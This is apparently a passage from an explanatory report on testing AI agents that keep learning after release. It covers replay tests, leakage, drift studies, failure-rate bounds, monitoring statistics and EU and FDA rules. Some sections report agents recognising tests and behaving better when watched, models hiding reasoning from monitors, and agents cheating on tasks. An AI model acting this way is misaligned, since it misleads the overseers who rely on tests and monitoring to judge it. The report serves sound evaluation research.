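| Qwen3.7-Plus, watcher | 26.3 | 28.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, cron | 38.7 | 55.2 | 45.7 |

Best-of-three helped in all six cases and cost about 1.6 times as much. Memory had a slightly larger average gain, 8.2 points compared with 6.7, but it was less consistent and made Luna worse with the sleep tool. Repeated runs often differed by more than ten points, so these averages don't show which method is better.

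Best-of-three works without any individual agent learning. It replaces an agent that started badly, so it suits tasks where the first few days show which agents have poor strategies. It did not consistently improve results on breakout news, where Jin and colleagues did not find this pattern of early failure. Both methods also need frequent, clear outcomes, as do the weighted notes in *Live-Evo*.

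In a more ambitious approach, a coding agent rewrote the harness every three days, using the logs and the outcomes so far. On breakout news, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11.2 without rewriting. When the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the harness, the average rose to 13.3, though the runs differed widely. When Luna rewrote its own harness, the average fell to 7.3. Sol added a second review of each proposed alert and adjusted how strict that review was as results came in. Luna wrote rigid rules, including a requirement that the headline contain at least one of 45 listed words, and 47 exceptions copied from headlines that had preceded earlier jumps. These rules fitted past news but failed on the next three days.

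### What can spoil a replay

A replay is a fair test only if no information from the future reaches the agent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it can, the first of which requires no leaked document. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a 2025 test includes the question among those with known answers, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues allowed this kind of shortcut.

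An agent in *ReLiveGym* could reason in a similar way. Only questions that closed during March counted towards the forecasting score. If a question about whether something would happen by December counted, the event had almost certainly happened. An agent that noticed this could raise its forecasts on such questions without reading any news. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

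Wrong dates can leak later information into a replayed test. Web pages change without a new date, and sidebars show current headlines beside old articles. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from before October 2024 about the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo. One result was dated January but mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the organisation won in October. Search rankings can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous only later.

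Jin and colleagues reduced both risks. They inferred each article's date from the date the publisher gave and the time the archive's crawler saved the page. Their search engine ranks articles by matching words, so it doesn't use associations learned from later events.

The model's training data may also cover the test period. Published knowledge cutoffs don't rule this out, because developers provide them to tell users when answers may become unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the right date for a presidential meeting in mid-November when the prompt changed its cutoff to November. It may have guessed, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues consider the model's release date the only strict limit, whereas Jin and colleagues relied on known cutoffs. Future models will have trained on news from March 2026, so researchers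 cannot fairly compare them with today's models on the same weeks of events. Jin and colleagues have released their tools for building newer replays.

Events within one period also depend on each other. An agent that treats one election outcome as certain may, if it guessed correctly, get dozens of related questions right and look like an excellent forecaster. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several separate periods. *ReLiveGym* has three periods for the breakout news and resolution tasks, but only one for each of the other tasks.

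Finally, an archive is incomplete. The only social media in *ReLiveGym* are ten Reddit forums about AI, and the earlier three-month forecasting test had only news articles. A replay of the politics example from news alone would omit the anonymous post on day 16 and its several hundred copies. The agent would first see the rumour on the newspaper's website, where it looks more credible, and could not notice that every version came from one account.

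### When the agent changes its own stream

Even a complete and correctly dated archive is limited because the people in it never react to the agent. Suppose a live agent recommends ten Reddit posts a day to a large audience. Some readers will open the posts and comment, which helps make the posts popular. In a replay, each post receives the same comments regardless of what the agent recommends.

The formal name for this effect is performative prediction. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data z come from a fixed process D, and it looks for weights θ that make the expected loss small:

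risk(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D

If the model's predictions influence events, the process itself depends on the model:

performative risk(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A replay can measure only how an agent performs on a fixed record of events, because the events were recorded while the agent was absent. It can't measure performance on data that the agent's own deployment changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes that case as a repeated cycle of fitting a model and then dealing with the changed data that its deployment produces.

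For example, let p be the probability of Maas's resignation that the politics agent publishes. A high figure weakens him, so the real probability becomes

f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p

Without the agent, the probability is 5 per cent, and over many such cases a forecast of 5 per cent would score best in a replay. But publishing that figure raises the real probability to 7.5 per cent. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 10 per cent, because f(0.10) = 0.10. If the agent instead publishes 31 per cent after the rumour, the real probability becomes 20.5 per cent. If it keeps correcting itself, its next forecasts are about 21, 15 and 13 per cent, approaching 10.

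The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect made reliable economic forecasts impossible. Some predictions make themselves less accurate, as when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted traffic jam. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts a later reply to Morgenstern, that a self-consistent forecast exists as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Such a forecast can still be harmful. At 10 per cent, the politics agent is perfectly accurate, but its forecast has doubled the minister's risk of losing his job.

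An agent that keeps learning can also mistake its own influence for evidence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a deployed model changes the environment that supplies its next round of training data. The same can happen with an agent's notes. If members discuss the agent's briefing online, the agent may read those posts the next day and record that talk of a resignation is growing. A loop of this kind occurred with Grok, when search results led a newer model to repeat a name from an older model's posts.

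A replay could test whether an agent later counts its own briefings as independent sources. The researcher would add the briefings to the searchable archive and wouldn't have to invent any replies. Testing how people's reactions change the agent would require another model to play the readers, so part of the replay would be invented.

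## What a test can establish about an agent that keeps changing

Suppose the politics agent works through a four-week replay and never sends a letter that a member hasn't approved. Its developer wants to conclude that the agent is safe to deploy. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The agent passed the test.
2. The deployed agent is the one that passed.
3. The input it will receive resembles the input in the test.
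4. The test measured the behaviour that matters.

A car maker relies on the same premises when it crash-tests one car and sells thousands of others, but it can at least build every car to the tested design. Similarly, if an AI system's weights, instructions and memory stay fixed, its developer can deploy exactly the files that passed.

An agent that keeps learning soon differs from the version that passed the test. The politics agent saves about 20 notes a day, so it has 560 at the end of the four-week test. After eight more weeks in use it has 1,680, two-thirds of them written since the test. The developer could instead deploy a fresh copy without any notes, but that copy would build up its own notes from different news. In both cases, the developer has tested one way that this combination of model, harness and update method can develop, and the deployed agent will develop differently.

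Unfamiliar input also does more damage to a learning agent than to a fixed model. A fixed model may answer badly during a strange week of news, but it recovers when the news returns to normal. A learning agent may save notes from that week that continue to affect its answers. Because changes in the input also change the agent, the developer can't check the two separately. The agent may even alter its own input, as when its published forecast weakens the minister Piet Maas.

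The other two premises are a problem for every AI system. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, did well in its release tests, but none of those tests measured how much it flattered users.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each request carries the same independent risk p that the agent sends an unapproved letter. The probability of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence:

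p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the bound is 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. If the real rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of that size would have no failures. When n is large, the bound is approximately 3/n.

Requests within a run are rarely independent. If the agent concludes on day 2 that members dislike being asked, and saves this as a note, it may skip the question for the next 26 days. Jin and colleagues saw habits of this kind in *ReLiveGym*, where repeated runs of the same agent often scored very differently. Suppose the 300 requests come from three runs, and a fault, once present, affects the whole run. The developer then has three trials instead of 300, and the bound on the share of faulty runs is

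1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63

Three perfect runs are therefore compatible with an agent that goes wrong in six runs out of ten.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the share of faulty runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Many agents probably fall between the two extremes. A rough correction is to divide the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per run and ρ is the correlation between requests in the same run. With 100 requests per run and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 requests count as about 28 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1 to about 10 per cent.

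Developers can often afford more runs. At $20 each, 59 runs would cost about $1,200. But if every run replays the same four weeks of news, the results show only how much the agent's behaviour varies by chance on that news. To find out how the agent handles other news, the developer needs to test it on other periods, and testing it on four separate months would still give a sample of only four.

Treating attempts as independent can also make a score look less precise than it is. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which an unchanged coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each. It succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. Across both sessions, it failed 83 of the tasks every time and solved ten every time, so most results were unlikely to change from one attempt to the next. The formula for independent attempts gives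 a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points for a session's score, but the estimate from variation within tasks was 1.01 points.

The smaller standard error is appropriate for comparing two agents on the same tasks. It is too small for predicting performance on new tasks, because four failures on an impossible task provide little more information than one. The standard error for new tasks, calculated from the same data, is about 3 points.

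### Faults that start after the test

A 28-day test cannot distinguish between two agents that behave identically until one develops a fault on day 40. A 60-day test would reveal this fault but not one that begins on day 70. The customer service agent that suddenly became less safe around round 60 would have passed a 50-round test. In the longest run by Zhao and colleagues, safety was still declining after more than 800 steps.

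The developer has to assume some connection between day 40 and the tested days to draw any conclusion about it. The simplest assumption is that a fault is equally likely to begin on any day. One clean 28-day run then puts the daily risk below about 10 per cent, which still allows a chance of up to 95 per cent that a fault will begin in the next 28 days. Ten clean runs lower that limit to 26 per cent.

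The assumption that risk stays constant is doubtful for an agent that accumulates notes. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' simulated offices, violations became more common as some memory designs stored more, so day 200 may be riskier than day 20. To check for this sooner, a developer can start some runs with several months of recorded notes already in memory. The developer can also cap the memory. An agent that keeps only its latest 560 notes will never hold more than it did in the four-week test, although the content of the notes will differ.

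### How to design a drift study

A drift study has to separate the effect of learning from everything else that may change during a month. The researcher asks the agent a fixed set of questions at the start and then at regular intervals. Zhao and colleagues tested their household agents every 20 steps. Each time, the harness should copy the agent, put the questions to the copy and then delete the copy. Otherwise the agent could save notes about the questions, and the test would change it.

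The test set should include requests for action, such as a letter that needs a member's approval, because an agent's answers and actions can change by different amounts. Factual questions need dated answers because the correct name for the finance minister changes on day 9.

Several comparison agents answer the same questions:

| Comparison agent | What it receives | What a difference from the learning agent suggests |
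|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | No stream | The total effect of the stream and the updates |
| Frozen copy with evidence | All items at once, in its context | An effect beyond what the evidence itself produces |
| Shuffled agent | The same items in another order | An effect of the order |
| Length-matched agent | The same amount of unrelated text | An effect of the content, not just the length |

If A is the learning agent's score and F is the score of the frozen copy without the stream, the estimated effect after t days is

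(Aₜ − A₀) − (Fₜ − F₀)

The frozen copy's score can change too. The company that supplies the model may update it, or the model that judges the answers may become stricter. Suppose the share of letters sent without approval rises from 4 to 15 per cent for the learning agent, and from 4 to 7 per cent for the frozen copy. The estimated effect of learning is 11 − 3 = 8 percentage points. The second frozen copy then helps show how much of that effect the evidence could justify.

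Shuffling news items needs care, because an agent that receives the correction about Maas before the rumour faces a different problem from the one in the original stream. The researcher can keep the original date on every item, or shuffle only items that don't depend on one another. The two agents may still be right to reach different conclusions partway through, so it is fairest to compare them at the end, when both have received everything.

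Each comparison also needs several runs. Suppose the estimated effect has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. With three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 12.4 points either side of the average, so an average effect of 8 points is compatible with no effect. With ten runs, it extends 3.6 points, and the same average would be convincing. The researcher should choose the questions, the scoring and the number of runs before seeing any results, because someone who examines 20 aspects of behaviour will probably find one that appears to have drifted by chance.

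### Testing on each item before learning from it

Prequential evaluation, also called test-then-train, is a method from streaming machine learning that needs no separate set of questions. As Cossu and colleagues describe it, the learner receives an input, makes a prediction, receives the right answer, updates its score and then learns from the example. Each item is new when it serves as a test, so the learner can't raise its score by memorising the answers. The politics agent could predict in the morning whether parliament will pass a bill that day, then score itself in the evening before saving anything about the vote.

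A running average reacts slowly to a change. Suppose the agent gets 900 of its first 1,000 predictions right and only 25 of the next 50. Its overall accuracy falls only from 90 to 88 per cent, although its accuracy on the latest 50 is 50 per cent. Tests should therefore report accuracy on recent predictions as well as overall accuracy.

Programs called drift detectors automate this comparison. According to Cossu and colleagues, some of them, such as ADWIN, track the learner's errors and are suited to detecting changes in what is true. Others compare new inputs with old ones and are better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of input. For the politics agent, error tracking works for forecasts but not for most briefings.

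Test-then-train also covers only what the stream contains. If no news about customs duties arrives for two months, the agent could forget everything it knew about them and its score would not drop. Fixed questions can reveal that loss, but they become outdated, so a long study needs both kinds of test.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

A statistical test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. For 52 independent weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

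1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

and the developer can expect two or three of them a year. Restoring an old version after each one would throw away good updates. Real checks share questions and notes, so they aren't fully independent and the actual chance is probably somewhat lower, but it remains far above 5 per cent.

The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by 52, the number of weekly checks in a year. Each check then raises an alarm only if its result would occur by chance less than 0.1 per cent of the time. This keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5 per cent, but moderate drift may go unnoticed because each week's evidence has to be convincing by itself.

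A sequential test combines the evidence from successive checks. Suppose a healthy agent skips the approval question in 2 per cent of test requests, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 6 per cent. A score starts at 1. Each failure (a skipped question) multiplies it by 0.06/0.02 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.94/0.98 = 0.96. After 100 requests, the score is about 0.15 with two failures, 15 with six and 45 with seven. The developer raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20. A healthy agent has at most a 1/20 chance of ever triggering the alarm, however often the developer checks the score. If the failure rate is 6 per cent from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 130 requests on average, or about six and a half weeks at 20 requests a week.

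This test is slow to detect a fault that begins late. After half a year of good behaviour, the score would typically be near 0.00005, and a new fault would have to raise it to 20. A variant called CUSUM resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A developer who uses it gives up the lifetime guarantee and instead chooses how rare false alarms should be. With a threshold of 1,000, a healthy agent goes on average at least 1,000 requests, or about a year, before a false alarm. A rise to 6 per cent then takes about three months to detect, and a rise to 20 per cent takes about two weeks. Slow, slight drift can therefore go undetected for months even with well-designed monitoring.

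### What an average conceals

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four similar questions. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and similar questions, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4.

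These figures don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the errors, so an agent that works mostly with text may do better. The models also worked without tools or a harness. But the gap between occasional and consistent success matters for any agent that repeats a task. If the politics agent has an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each morning's briefing right, its chance of getting 28 in a row right is 0.97²⁸, or 43 per cent.

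An average also hides which requests fail. One agent may make mistakes at random in 3 per cent of its letters, while another always makes a mistake in letters about customs duties, which are 3 per cent of the total. A rule that sends customs letters to a person for checking would protect members from the second agent's errors but hardly help with the first's. Similarly, weekly scores of 95, 95, 95 and 75 average 90, although the last week may be the start of a serious decline. A useful report gives the scores by week, by type of request and by run, including the worst run.

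Small failure rates add up over many decisions. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat instead of doing a task as instructed. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 4.1 per cent. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that met 20 comparable temptations a day for four weeks would cheat four or five times. Temptations may be rarer in ordinary work than in a test designed to produce them, so this calculation is only an illustration.

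### When an agent recognises a test

An agent may behave better in a test because it recognises the test. Suppose its real failure rate is f, it recognises a share r of the test requests, and it never fails on those. The test then finds a failure rate of

(1 − r) · f

With f = 5 per cent and r = 0.8, the test result is 1 per cent. More requests would make this wrong figure more precise without correcting it. An agent could recognise a replay as a test from several clues, such as a clock that stops while the model works and people who never respond to the agent. A learning agent could also remember earlier tests, which is another reason to question a copy and then delete it.

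Developers can mix test requests into ordinary work and compare the results with what the agent does in real use. This comparison depends on monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

The institute's own tests suggest that monitoring is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), adds that models can increasingly do difficult work without writing out their reasoning, and that they sometimes behave differently when monitored. According to the same report, models were better at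 leaving things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but the study has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

A developer who can't predict a learning agent's behaviour from a test usually relies on observing it after release, but those observations may miss what the test missed. Records that the agent can't edit, such as a mail server's log of sent emails, are safer evidence than the agent's own account of its work.

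### Saving, retesting and restoring versions

A developer can make the deployed agent resemble the tested one more closely by controlling when updates take effect. The politics agent could save new notes in a separate area during the week. On Sunday, the harness would add them to a copy of the agent and test it on the fixed questions, and the copy would replace the deployed agent only if it passed. Notes could then wait up to a week, which is too long for news such as the appointment of a new minister. Facts that have a date and come from a reliable source could therefore take effect at once, while changes to how the agent works would wait for the test.

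Each saved version should contain everything that affects behaviour, including the weights or exact model version, the instructions, the memory and the harness's code. If the supplier replaces the model, restoring last month's memory won't bring back the agent's earlier behaviour.

Staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests miss. The developer gives the new version to a small share of users first and compares it with the old one. If a fault affects one request in 200 and the first group sends 300 independent requests, the chance that it occurs at least once is

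1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ = 0.78

Someone still has to recognise it as a fault. Staged release works less well for drift that builds up over weeks, because the first group uses the new version for only a few days.

Saved versions also have to go back far enough to predate the fault. If slow drift takes three months to detect, a developer who keeps only the last four weekly versions may find that all of them have the fault. Older versions take little storage when the memory is text, but large sets of weights take more.

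Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, is harder for a learning agent than for ordinary software. If the developer finds a harmful habit on day 28 and restores the agent from day 7, the agent will again address letters to Eva Hartog, who left office on day 9. The developer also needs the original news items so that the restored agent can relearn the facts without the habit. If the habit came from the items themselves, or from the way the agent condenses them, relearning from them may recreate it.

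### Rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The category covers certain safety components and regulated products, and listed uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but the politics agent probably would not.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. If a hiring agent recommends mostly applicants from one university, and later learns from the careers of the people hired, it will have little evidence about anyone else. A test for this would compare the agent with a copy that doesn't learn from those outcomes.

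Before a high-risk system reaches the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to a learning system if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, describes such learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. An agent that rewrites its own instructions seems to fit this description even if its weights never change.

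Under the exemption, the provider in effect claims that the deployed system stays within a tested range, rather than that it is the same system that was tested. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, explains that learning from users or the environment must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. This suits a system that only recalibrates a score. An agent can write an unlimited variety of notes, so its provider would have to define the range by behaviour. For example, the provider might let the agent learn facts about companies but not change its rules on approval, and roll it back if its score on the fixed questions fell by a set amount.

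CERRE also describes a case in which this approach falls short. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and others to advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. An update that the provider planned and declared in advance makes the first system more accurate. The others may then receive scores outside the range they were tested on, and could perform worse even though nobody changed them. Teams of agents that read one another's notes could have the same problem.

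CERRE points out that general-purpose systems fit the framework poorly because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version with. An agent might also start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. If the politics agent began to compare applicants for a job at the association, it would be unclear who was responsible for the change of purpose. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions.

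These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It kept the exemption for changes fixed in advance. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and it is debatable whether a year of accumulated learning is such a change. The regulation also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring after release. According to Recital 155, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, such monitoring is meant to help providers address risks from learning systems sooner.

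The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to market a device. Under FDA guidance issued in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. An update that fails the agreed tests falls outside the plan, even if the plan describes that change.

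### Claims that a four-week test can support

The table assumes a replay of one four-week period with ten runs, fixed questions and the comparison agents described above.

| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can make a particular mistake | Strong | One confirmed case is enough |
| Learning changed the agent's behaviour in this period | Strong, if the effect exceeds the variation between runs | The frozen copy shows what would have happened without learning |
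| The content of the notes caused the change, not their length | Strong, under the same condition | The length-matched agent received as much text |
| One update method forgets less than another on this stream | Strong, under the same condition | Both methods faced the same items and questions |
| The agent seldom goes wrong within four weeks | Weak | Ten clean runs still allow 26 per cent of runs to be faulty |
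| It would do as well on another month's news | Weak | All ten runs replayed the same month |
| It would behave as well with a year of notes | Weak at best | Only runs that start with a large memory bear on this |
| It will not begin to drift in its sixth month | None without further assumptions | The fault may start after the test |
| It behaves the same when nobody is testing it | None from the test alone | The agent may recognise the replay |
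| Its own posts will not distort what it later learns | None | People in a recording don't react to the agent |
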